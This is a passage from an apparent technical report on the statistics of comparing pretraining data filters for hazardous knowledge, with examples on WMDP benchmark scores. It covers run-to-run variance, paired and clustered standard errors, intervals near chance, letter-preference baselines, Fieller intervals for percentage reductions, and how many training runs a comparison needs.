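| Source of error | More questions | More runs | Same questions for both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | Shrinks | No change | Cancels |
| Filter-by-question interaction | Shrinks | No change | Remains |
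| Run effect | No change | Shrinks | Remains |
| Run-by-question interaction | Shrinks | Shrinks | Remains |
| Decoding noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Remains |

With one run per filter, adding test questions does not reduce the run effect, even if the test has a million of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same problem in tests graded by a language model. Each grader favours some systems over others, and only using more graders can average out that bias.

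The run effect also can't be detected in the data from a single pair of models. A developer can subtract one model's result from the other's on every question and calculate a standard error from the spread of those differences. That spread includes both kinds of interaction. But a run effect changes all the differences by roughly the same amount, so it doesn't change their spread and can't be distinguished from an effect of the filter.

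Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates sources of error that shrink with averaging, such as the choice of questions or the wording of the prompt, from fixed decisions such as the scoring method. Averaging over more runs or questions does not remove the effect of using lettered answers instead of the cloze format. A developer who is unsure about such a decision can only report results for each option.

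### An example with 868 questions

For a model that scores close to 25% on the 868 biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75/868) ≈ 0.0147, or about 1.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends about 2.9 points on either side of the score. If two models answered separate sets of 868 questions and each score had a standard error of 1.47 points, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.47 × √2, or 2.08 points.

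In practice both models answer the same questions, so a paired comparison is possible. Miller recommends one whenever researchers have the answers to individual questions. For two models with equal standard errors, the paired standard error of the difference is

1.47 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.47 points, the same as for a single score.

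The agreement between seeds that van der Wal and colleagues measured suggests a correlation of 0.5 is plausible. At a kappa of 0.5, two runs choose the same letter on 62.5% of questions. If each run is right on 25% of questions, and the two agree equally often on right and wrong answers, both are right on 0.25 × 0.625, or 15.6%, of questions. Independent guesses would both be right on 6.25%. Dividing the difference, 0.09375, by the variance of 0.1875 gives a correlation of 0.5.

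Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 would produce. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, pairing lowered the difference needed for significance from 11 to 8 points. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowered it to between 2 and 4 points.

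But Wang also found that models near chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU behave more like independent guessers, which matters when comparing filters. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error in this example would be 1.86 points, and with no correlation it would be 2.08, the same as without pairing. Pairing requires no extra resources, but a developer should calculate the correlation from the answers instead of assuming it.

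None of these figures includes a run effect. If the run effect has a standard deviation of 1 point and the developer trains one run per filter, it adds 2 × 1² = 2 to the variance of the difference.

| Comparison, one run per filter | Standard error from the questions | With a 1-point run effect added |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.08 | 2.51 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 1.47 | 2.04 |

Accounting for variation between training runs would widen a paired 95% interval from ±2.9 to ±4.0 points. A developer who ignored this variation would declare a difference between two equally good filters about 16% of the time, instead of 5%.

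Adding the full 1 point may be a mistake, however. The seed variance in the previous section is the spread of scores on a fixed set of questions. It already contains the run-by-question interaction, which the paired standard error also contains. At a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same recipe, half of the variance of 0.1875 comes from this interaction. Over 868 questions, that gives

√(0.094/868) ≈ 1.04 points.

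Runs with no run effect would therefore show a seed variance of about 1 point on this test, and the correct standard error for the paired comparison would still be 1.47.

If the spread between runs consists entirely of run-by-question interaction, the paired standard error covers it, and two models, one per filter, are enough for a valid interval. Whether the spread meets this condition has to be tested by experiment.

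### How much of the spread between runs is real

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2024) found almost no run effect in standard image classifiers. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Scores on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

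Jordan then split the test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on one half had almost no advantage on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the single best run was no better than average there.

This happened because each run's mistakes were nearly independent from image to image. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. When mistakes are independent, scores on a finite test still vary from run to run, but the variation shrinks as the test grows.

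This leads to a way of separating the run effect from the interaction:

V(run) ≈ observed variance between runs − (average variance of a single question between runs)/Q.

On CIFAR-10, the run effect had a standard deviation of 0.033 points and accounted for about a twentieth of the observed variance. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, and found an overall standard deviation of 0.118 points, but only 0.034 for the run effect.

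Jordan also found substantial run effects in three situations, including short training and unstable training. When models trained for four passes over the CIFAR-10 data instead of 64, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and nearly all of it (0.52) was a run effect. Training was unstable when Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, an older language model. The standard deviation there was 2.24 points and the run effect was 2.08, compared with 0.80 and 0.21 for the smaller version.

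The third exception was a test set unlike the training data. On three collections of unusual images, such as sketches, the same 1,000 ImageNet networks had run effects of 0.18 to 0.26 points, five to eight times the figure for ordinary photographs. It may apply to hazard filters, because they remove the training text that most resembles the hazard test. Pretraining also usually uses most of its text only once, which may make it more like Jordan's short runs than the long ones.

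### Testing Jordan's result on language models

Published seed measurements allow a rough check for a run effect. If runs make independent mistakes on each question, the spread between their scores cannot be larger than the ordinary question-sampling standard error, √(p(1 − p)/Q). A larger spread means there is a run effect, while a smaller one is inconclusive.

The table shows this check for the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained. The limit is their 95% interval divided by 1.96. The last column gives the smallest run effect that would explain the excess. All figures are in percentage points, and the spreads are averages over 21 checkpoints.

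| Test | Questions | Limit without a run effect | Observed spread between seeds | Smallest run effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| MMLU, lettered format | 14,042 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3,610 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11,313 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
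| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 1.40 | 0.80 | None needed |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 | 0.21 | None needed |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 0.40 | 0.22 | None needed |

Jordan's result seems to hold for some language tests but not others. Wang reached a similar conclusion by testing pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. On Natural Questions, more pairs differed significantly than question-sampling error alone would produce, while on HellaSwag fewer did.

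Some of the excesses are uncertain. The gap for TriviaQA is small enough that it could be chance with ten runs. The averages also include early checkpoints, where we would expect larger run effects based on Jordan's results. For the finished models on lettered MMLU, the spread is 0.49 points against a limit of 0.37. If there were no run effect, ten runs would show a spread that large about 7% of the time.

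Smaller models provide stronger evidence of a real run effect. Allen-Zhu reported a 4-point swing on LAMBADA among 1.3-billion-parameter models, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. LAMBADA has 5,153 passages, so independent mistakes could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points. Unless the swing includes models trained with different recipes, the run effect had a standard deviation of more than a point.

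Lettered MMLU is the best guide to WMDP, because it has the same format and the models scored at chance. A run effect also has an obvious possible cause here. A model that does not know the answers may favour one letter across all the questions, and its score then depends on how often that letter is correct. In the cloze format there are no letters to prefer, and the excess disappears.

If the run effect on WMDP is about 0.5 points, as the lettered MMLU figures suggest, the paired standard error in the 868-question example rises only from 1.47 to about 1.6 points. For a single pair of stable runs on a test this short, the questions and the interactions would then contribute more to the error than the run effect. The 0.5-point estimate comes from unfiltered models, and one unstable run would invalidate it.

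A team with several runs per filter can measure the run effect directly by applying Jordan's formula to its saved answers. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) shows that the question-level part of this calculation is practical. It estimated the variance between seeds for each of about 20,000 questions, using eight of the 410-million-parameter *PolyPythias* runs.

### When one run goes wrong

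*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a large run effect. The team fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, with the same data and settings but different seeds, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference the team had measured between datasets and recipes, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

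The paper gets its ratio of about two by comparing this range with a question-sampling error of ±3.4 points. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the ratio of the standard deviation to the standard error is about 2.5. But the paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

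Most of the spread came from one bad run, as the other two differed by 0.2 points. The model from the bad run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and scored about 20 points lower than they did on logic questions. Those failures had a shared cause, so a longer test would not have averaged them out.

This is consistent with Jordan, whose unstable BERT models behaved in much the same way. Answer lines could be missing only because the Greek test required written answers. WMDP is scored from letter probabilities, which always yield an answer, so this failure could not occur there. But pretraining runs can fail in other ways, as the two *PolyPythias* outliers did.

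Repeating only the last stage of a multi-stage training run with new seeds could also understate the variance. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens and then on a final 50 billion, so repeating only the final stage would take less than a tenth of the compute. In *GSLM2* (2026), a study of models trained on recorded speech, the two stages are an encoder that learns to represent sound and a language model trained on its output. Assuming that the two stages contribute independently, the encoder's seed accounted for between 67% and 98% of the training variance, depending on the test, so repeating only the language-model stage would have missed most of it.

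### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that each question provides independent information. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get all the questions about it wrong.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which treats the group as the unit that researchers draw at random. For every pair of questions in the same group, the calculation multiplies the two questions' differences from the average score and adds the product to the usual variance. If a model tends to get questions within a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

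Accounting for clustering can raise the standard error substantially. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, it raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it rose by 10%.

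WMDP questions do not come with passages, but several may cover the same organism or laboratory method. If the 868 questions fell into groups of four with a correlation of 0.2 inside each group, the standard error would increase by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.2), from 1.47 to 1.86 points. The standard error of a paired comparison increases if the *differences* between the models cluster, which they probably do, because a filter that removes the documents about one organism affects every question about it. A developer could group the questions by subject before testing and use Miller's clustered formula for paired differences.

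### Resampling questions, runs or both

Madaan and colleagues used the bootstrap to resample questions, but it can also resample runs. For simple averages it is no more accurate than a formula. Miller considers it unnecessary in most cases, and Wang shows that bootstrapping over questions gives practically the same answer as the paired formula. The bootstrap's advantage is that the same procedure can handle several sources of error, but the developer has to choose what to resample.

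Resampling only the questions gives an interval that applies just to the models that were trained, because those models stay fixed. If only the training runs are resampled, the interval covers the filters' effects, but only on the exact questions used. A claim about how the filters affect hazardous knowledge in general requires resampling both.

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), researchers trained BERT 25 times with different seeds, then tested two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text with the pronouns swapped. One method briefly continued training the 25 existing models, and the other trained 25 new models from scratch. The bias score, which measured how closely a model's pronoun mistakes followed the real share of women in 60 occupations, averaged 0.256 for continued training and 0.192 for training from scratch.

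A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The same data gave three different p-values:

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Someone who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear improvement, but the test covered only 60 occupations, which was too few to show one even with fifty training runs.

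For a filter comparison, each round of the double bootstrap draws Q questions at random and uses the same draw for every model. It then draws R runs separately for each filter and calculates the difference between the two filters' average scores. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

The double bootstrap needs more runs than most filter studies have. Resampling three runs with replacement gives only ten different combinations and understates the standard deviation of the run effect by 18% on average. With one run, every draw contains the same model, so the procedure reduces to a bootstrap over questions and leaves out the run effect. It also counts the run-by-question interaction up to three times, so the interval can be too wide when the interaction is the main source of noise.

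*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), an image recognition study with four seeds per setting, describes its bootstrap intervals as showing only the variation among those four runs. It does not use them as significance tests, and it plots the result for every seed. A filter study with three or four runs per variant could sensibly do the same. It could also publish each run's answer to every question, so that other researchers can calculate the run effect and both interactions.

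## Confidence intervals for hazard scores close to guessing

An effective filter lowers the hazard score towards 25%, the chance level. Near that level, most of a model's correct answers are lucky guesses, so a little remaining knowledge is hard to distinguish from luck. Even a model with no hazardous knowledge may not score exactly 25%. Both problems get worse when a developer reports the result as a percentage reduction, as Chen and colleagues did for Anthropic's filter.

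### How guessing hides knowledge

The simplest account of a multiple-choice score assumes that a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With k options, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k.

With four options, solving for s gives

s = (accuracy − 25%)/75%.

A 1-point change in accuracy therefore corresponds to a 1.33-point change in the share of questions answered without guessing, and the standard error grows by the same factor. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, so by this formula they answered 11.6% and 7.7% of the questions without guessing.

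Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of 868 questions, or about 87. It guesses on the other 781 and gets about 195 of them right, though luck can move that number by about 24 either way (95% range). A developer who uses the score to estimate how many answers the model knows could therefore get anything from 55 to 119.

The table compares a four-option test with one that requires written answers, which rules out lucky guesses. The last column shows how many times as many questions the four-option test needs to estimate s equally well, which is 1 + 1/(3s).

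| Share of answers known | Expected score | Share of question-sampling variance due to guessing | Questions needed, relative to a test without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.0% | 29% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 62.5% | 40% | 1.7 times |
| 25% | 43.8% | 57% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 32.5% | 77% | 4.3 times |
| 5% | 28.8% | 87% | 7.7 times |

On 868 questions, the standard error of the score is slightly smaller at 25% (1.47 points) than at 50% (1.70). Measuring knowledge is still difficult near 25% because so little of it remains and guessing adds the most noise. Scoring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking its choice right or wrong, can avoid some of this noise.

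Real models also have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two wrong options, but has to guess between the other two, would score 50%. The formula would then give s = 1/3, which implies that the model knows a third of the answers, though it knows none for certain. For this reason, s is best read as a rescaled score rather than a count of known facts.

Some benchmarks now publish this rescaled score. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score. Rescaling makes scores easier to compare across tests, but it increases the signal and the noise equally, so it doesn't make a small difference easier to detect.

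### Normal, Wilson and Bayesian intervals at 25%

The 95% intervals used so far are *normal* intervals, whose standard error is calculated as if the measured score were the true score. This is a poor assumption on a short test, where the two scores may be far apart.

The *Wilson* interval avoids this by trying every possible true score. It keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, using the standard error that each candidate would produce. For a measured score p on Q questions, with z = 1.96, its limits are

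[p + z²/(2Q) ± z√(p(1 − p)/Q + z²/(4Q²))] / (1 + z²/Q).

A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior, which is an assumption about which true scores are plausible, and updates it using the results. Under the usual prior, every true score from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Updating this prior with c correct answers out of Q gives a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and Q − c + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%.

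These are the three intervals for a measured score of exactly 25%:

| Questions | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 to 44.0% | 11.2 to 46.9% | 11.3 to 47.2% |
| 100 | 16.5 to 33.5% | 17.5 to 34.3% | 17.5 to 34.3% |
| 408 (WMDP chemistry) | 20.8 to 29.2% | 21.0 to 29.4% | 21.0 to 29.4% |
| 868 (reduced WMDP biology) | 22.1 to 27.9% | 22.2 to 28.0% | 22.2 to 28.0% |

On WMDP the choice of interval barely matters, since the limits differ by at most 0.2 points, but it matters more on short tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal interval on large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came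 close to 95% even on the smallest tests.

Much of that shortfall comes from very high and very low scores. If a model gets every question wrong, the normal interval has zero width, which would imply certainty. For a model with a true score of 25% on 100 questions, the normal interval contains that score between 94 and 95% of the time, close to the intended rate.

Filter developers are most likely to run into the problem when they split a test by topic. WMDP's biology questions cover six topics, including virology and reverse genetics, and a developer might want to know whether a filter worked on each. Bowyer and colleagues argue for treating such parts as separate small tests. They also found that normal intervals for the difference between two models are too narrow on short tests, even when both models answer the same questions. A Bayesian method that accounted for the pairing gave much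 better intervals.

None of these intervals includes variation between training runs. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, reports Wilson intervals and states that they leave out variation between repeated runs of the same model. It treats two models as different only if their intervals do not overlap. For two equally precise scores, this rule requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, whereas an ordinary test of two independent scores requires 2.8. A developer who used the rule to compare filters would miss many real differences. *AusClinBench* also runs a paired test on each pair of models as a check.

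Some models have true scores below 25%, the score expected from guessing. A prior that rules out scores below 25% would narrow the Bayesian interval for a score close to chance, but it would be wrong for these models.

### Why a model without hazardous knowledge may not score 25%

A model's preference for one letter may cause the extra spread on lettered MMLU, and it can also move the model's expected score away from 25%. The expected score is the sum, over the four letters, of how often the model picks each letter times how often that letter is correct. If each letter is correct equally often, the expected score is 25% whatever the model's preferences. Otherwise it can be higher or lower.

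Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured this on multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. In a set of 8,128 questions, the correct answer was A 29.0% of the time and D only 22.3%. Ovcharov showed thirteen models the options without the questions and calculated the score each model would earn from its letter preferences alone. These scores ranged from 23.7% to 28.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose A on 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%. Its preference for A accounts for almost all of that score, which could be mistaken for knowledge.

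A gap of five points between two models with no relevant knowledge is larger than the effect that Chen and colleagues reported. Letter preferences could also change from one training run to another, so a developer can't assume that they cancel when comparing filters. Developers can correct for these preferences by asking each question four times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the content of the options, its four accuracies add up to 100% and so average exactly 25%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct answer was A and 65.0% when it was D. Its average across all four letters was 35.7%, so its choices depended partly on the content of the options, despite a strong preference for D. This procedure takes four times as much testing but no extra training.

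Scores can also fall below 25% because of how researchers chose the questions. Ovcharov started with 11,990 questions and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, leaving 8,128. Haiku scored only 20.4% on these with the question hidden. With so many questions, chance alone would almost never produce a score that low. The rest of the gap came from the selection, which kept questions on which the option Haiku tended to choose was wrong, so choosing the same way again lowered its score.

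O'Brien and colleagues used a similar procedure to drop 405 of the biology questions. The three models they used had scored 50 to 55% on the full set without seeing the questions. They score 27 to 34% on the remaining 868, so the reduced test still contains some clues. Removing more questions might not help with stronger models. GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of Ovcharov's reduced set correctly without seeing the questions, although Haiku scored below chance on the same set.

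The clues in WMDP are fairly simple. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right by O'Brien and colleagues' count and 42% according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The latter study also found that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are usually correct. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, tended to pick "All of the above" even when the researchers moved it to the top of the list. This model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it answered 39 of those correctly in every order even without seeing the question.

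Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on six benchmarks and found that most scored well above chance without the questions. Training a model on the test data raised these scores, and the researchers concluded that contamination was the main cause. Contamination does not seem necessary to explain the WMDP scores. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of O'Brien and colleagues' three guessers, got 54.7% of the biology questions right from the options alone, and its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out.

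Using these clues may require some biology. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter lowered the score on the 405 guessable questions from 73.3 to 49.1%, a drop of 24 points. On the other 868, the score fell 8.5 points, from 43.2 to 34.7%. If the clues were only length and phrasing, filtering out biology text should have had little effect on the model's ability to use them. A model that has read a lot of virology may be better at spotting which option resembles a real finding, even without knowing the answer. Filtering could therefore change the score that a model would get without hazardous knowledge.

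Some questions may also test knowledge that the filter was never supposed to remove. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes another method of removing knowledge from a trained model, reports that people who read 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions judged 20 of them harmless. The tested model, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58%. If it guessed on the 108 hazardous questions and still got 58% of the harmless ones right, it would score

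(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%.

If the model answered all the harmless questions correctly, it would score 37%, the same as its score after the treatment. The lower expected score is uncertain because the share of harmless questions was estimated from a sample of only 128. The Wilson interval for that share is 10 to 23%, which gives an expected score between 28 and 33%.

Results also depend heavily on the test format. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' study, lists scores for that model and seven trained on filtered data. The filtered models scored 33 to 38% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but only 24 to 29% on the 1,076 cloze questions, where a model cannot compare the options. For the model with the strictest filtering throughout, the reduction relative to a 25% reference point was 42% on the multiple-choice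 test and 105% on the cloze test. A reduction above 100% makes no sense under the guessing model, and occurred because this model scored 24.4% on the cloze questions, well within the sampling error of 25%. That score is compatible with no hazardous knowledge, but showing that the model has none would require an equivalence test.

A developer can check the reference point for each trained model by counting how often each letter is correct, rotating the correct answer through all four letters, and testing the model with the questions hidden. The result will still have an error bar about as wide as the hazard score's.

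### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how these uncertainties affect a published result. They built six kinds of classifier and pretrained models on data from three filters. The first filter used only a small fine-tuned classifier. The second also removed documents with a high density of named entities from a hazard list. The third was the two-step filter, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the larger model.

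The researchers trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For each filter, they tried a range of thresholds and plotted how much hazardous and useful knowledge remained. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

For multiple-choice tests, they reported a relative score:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%)/(unfiltered accuracy − 25%).

A value of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and 0 means it reduced the model's performance to chance. For prose and code they used *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. They divided the filtered model's perplexity by the unfiltered model's and subtracted the result from 2, so 1 again means no change and higher is better.

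The main trade-off was with harmless chemistry and biology, which an overly strict filter damaged most. Adding the list of named entities did not consistently improve on the small classifier alone. The two-step filter slightly raised the hazard score. Chen and colleagues suggest that their labelled documents may not have resembled real pretraining text. That could explain why a filter failed to lower the score, but it does not easily explain an increase. Noise seems more likely, since removing hazardous documents should not increase a model's knowledge of weapons.

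The mathematics results also suggest a lot of noise, because filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. A stricter threshold removes everything a looser one does and more, so any real damage to mathematics should generally grow with strictness. The mixed results probably reflect random differences between runs, the limited number of questions, or both. The hazard scores came from the same training runs, though the two tests may not be equally noisy. Chen and colleagues found no clear harm on the other four tests of useful ability.

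They then chose the small classifier alone and reported its results at a threshold of 0.939. The hazard score fell from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%, and they found no significant drop on any test of useful ability. Choosing a filter by its score tends to exaggerate its benefit, since the filter with the best score is more likely than the others to have benefited from chance. The same applies to the threshold if they chose it using the same scores. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would probably show a somewhat smaller effect.

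### Putting an interval on the 33% reduction

The reported reduction is 1 − 5.8/8.7, where 5.8 and 8.7 are the filtered and unfiltered models' scores in points above chance. Chen and colleagues give no interval for it. Calculating one requires the standard error of each score, but they do not say what ±0.4 measures, which part of WMDP they used, or how many questions it had.

The reported ±0.4 is too small to be ordinary question-sampling error. For a score of 33.7%, a standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions, and Li and colleagues' original benchmark had only 4,157. If ±0.4 is a 95% interval, it would require more than 50,000. It is unknown what ±0.4 measures, so an outside reader can only calculate the interval under different assumptions.

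The simplest way to get an interval for a ratio is the *delta method*, which treats the ratio as if it changed in a straight line with small errors in the two scores. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

(5.8/8.7) × √((e/5.8)² + (e/8.7)²),

where e is the standard error of each score. If ±0.4 is one standard error, this gives 0.055, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 22.5 to 44%.

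Suppose Chen and colleagues used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, about 1,700 in total. Question sampling alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.15 points. If the errors are independent, the delta method gives an interval of 2 to 64%.

The lower limit of 2% cannot be right. Under the same assumptions, the difference between the two scores is 2.9 ± 3.2 points, which includes zero, so the interval for the percentage reduction must include 0% too. The delta method produces this error because it doesn't account for how sharply a ratio changes when its denominator is small and uncertain.

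### Fieller's interval

*Fieller's interval*, which E. C. Fieller developed in the 1940s, handles this correctly. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains how it works. Let y be the filtered model's points above chance and x the unfiltered model's. If the true ratio of y to x is ρ, then y − ρx should differ from zero only by noise. If x and y have independent errors with the same standard error e, the standard error of y − ρx is e√(1 + ρ²). Fieller's interval contains every value of ρ for which y − ρx is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

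For example, a 0% reduction means ρ = 1. Then y − ρx is 5.8 − 8.7, or −2.9, and its standard error is 1.15 × √2, or 1.63. This is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so the interval includes a 0% reduction. A 70% reduction means ρ = 0.3. Then y − ρx is 3.19 with a standard error of 1.20. This is 2.7 standard errors from zero, so the interval excludes a 70% reduction. The limits of the interval are the reductions that put y − ρx exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, which are −4% and 61%. A negative reduction means that the filter raised the hazard score.

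The table shows Fieller's interval under several assumptions. The last two rows use a paired comparison, because both models presumably answered the same questions. The assumed correlation between the models' results is 0.5, which may be too high when scores are near chance. The final row also includes a run effect with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the rough estimate from lettered MMLU.

| Assumption | 95% interval for the relative reduction |
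|---|---|
| ±0.4 is a 95% interval | 28 to 39% |
| ±0.4 is one standard error | 22 to 44% |
| 1,700 questions, unpaired | −4 to 61% |
| 1,700 questions, paired | 8 to 56% |
| 1,700 questions, paired, with a run effect | 3 to 59% |

The first two rows are the most favourable to the filter, but they apply only if ±0.4 includes every source of error that matters. That margin is too small to include error from question sampling, so these rows can at most describe the filter's effect on the particular questions in the test. The paired rows are more realistic for hazardous knowledge in general. Judging by them, the filter probably lowered the score, but the reduction could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half.

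All five rows use 25% as the reference point. If letter preferences shifted it within the range Ovcharov found, from 23.7% to 28.7%, the reduction calculated from the same two scores could be anywhere from 29% to 58%. The 2.9-point difference would not change as long as both models had the same reference point.

### Why relative reductions become unstable near chance

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains Fieller's method visually. It plots x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, so the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point is the ratio y/x. An ellipse around the point shows the uncertainty in both measurements. The slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse are the confidence limits for the ratio.

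When the unfiltered model scores far above chance, the ellipse is far from the origin and the two lines are close together. As its score falls towards chance, the ellipse moves closer to the vertical axis and the lines spread apart. Once the ellipse reaches that axis, one of the possible lines is vertical, so the ratio has no finite limit.

In the next table, the filter always removes exactly a third of the unfiltered model's points above chance. Every score has an independent standard error of 1.15 points.

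| Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Difference in points | Fieller interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.0% | 38.3% | 6.7 ± 3.2 | 19 to 46% |
| 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 ± 3.2 | −4 to 61% |
| 30.0% | 28.3% | 1.7 ± 3.2 | −47 to 79% |
| 28.0% | 27.0% | 1.0 ± 3.2 | −215 to 109% |
| 27.0% | 26.3% | 0.7 ± 3.2 | No finite limits |

The interval for the difference has the same width in every row, but the interval for the reduction widens until it is useless. It becomes unbounded when the unfiltered score is less than 1.96 standard errors above the reference point. Even with no run effect, this happens at scores below about 27.9% on 868 questions and below about 29.2% on the 408 chemistry questions. Small models often score in this range, so a relative reduction is a poor summary of experiments that use them.

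Franz cites a proof that infinite intervals are unavoidable. Any method that always produces finite limits for a ratio, including the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap, can give intervals that contain the true value far less often than they should. The delta method is a good approximation when the unfiltered score is many standard errors above chance. With a standard error of 0.4 points, the delta method's limits for Anthropic's filter differ from Fieller's by less than a point.

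Training more seeds helps only if the developer averages the scores before calculating the percentage reduction. Suppose three unfiltered models score 4, 3 and 0.5 points above chance, and the matching filtered models each score 2. The separate reductions are 50%, 33% and −300%, which average −72%. This average is negative, as if the filter had raised hazard scores, only because one unfiltered model happened to score close to chance. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 points for the unfiltered models and 2 for the filtered ones, a reduction of 20%.

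Adding seeds would not reliably fix an average of separate ratios, because a denominator that can fall close to zero occasionally produces a ratio so extreme that it dominates the average. Averages of the scores themselves become more precise with every run. A developer should therefore average the scores, report the difference in percentage points with its interval, and give the unfiltered score next to it. A developer who also needs a relative reduction can calculate it once from the averages, using Fieller's interval.

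## How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference between the filters relative to the standard deviation across seeds. If both are 1 point, a developer needs about 17 runs per filter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is 3 points instead, four runs per filter are enough.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose a developer trains n runs on each of two filter variants, and single runs of either variant have a standard deviation of σ. Each variant's mean score has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of

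σ√(2/n).

The developer declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors, which keeps the false-positive rate at 5%. If the true difference is Δ, the measured gaps form a bell curve around Δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. To have 80% power, the true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

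Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n).

Solving for the number of runs gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)².

Because the ratio is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, where the standard deviation of scores between seeds was about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 seeds per variant, a 3-point gain would take 44, and a 2-point gain would take 99.

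For a filter comparison, σ is the standard deviation between complete training runs. The rule leaves out the filter-by-question interaction, which extra runs do not reduce.

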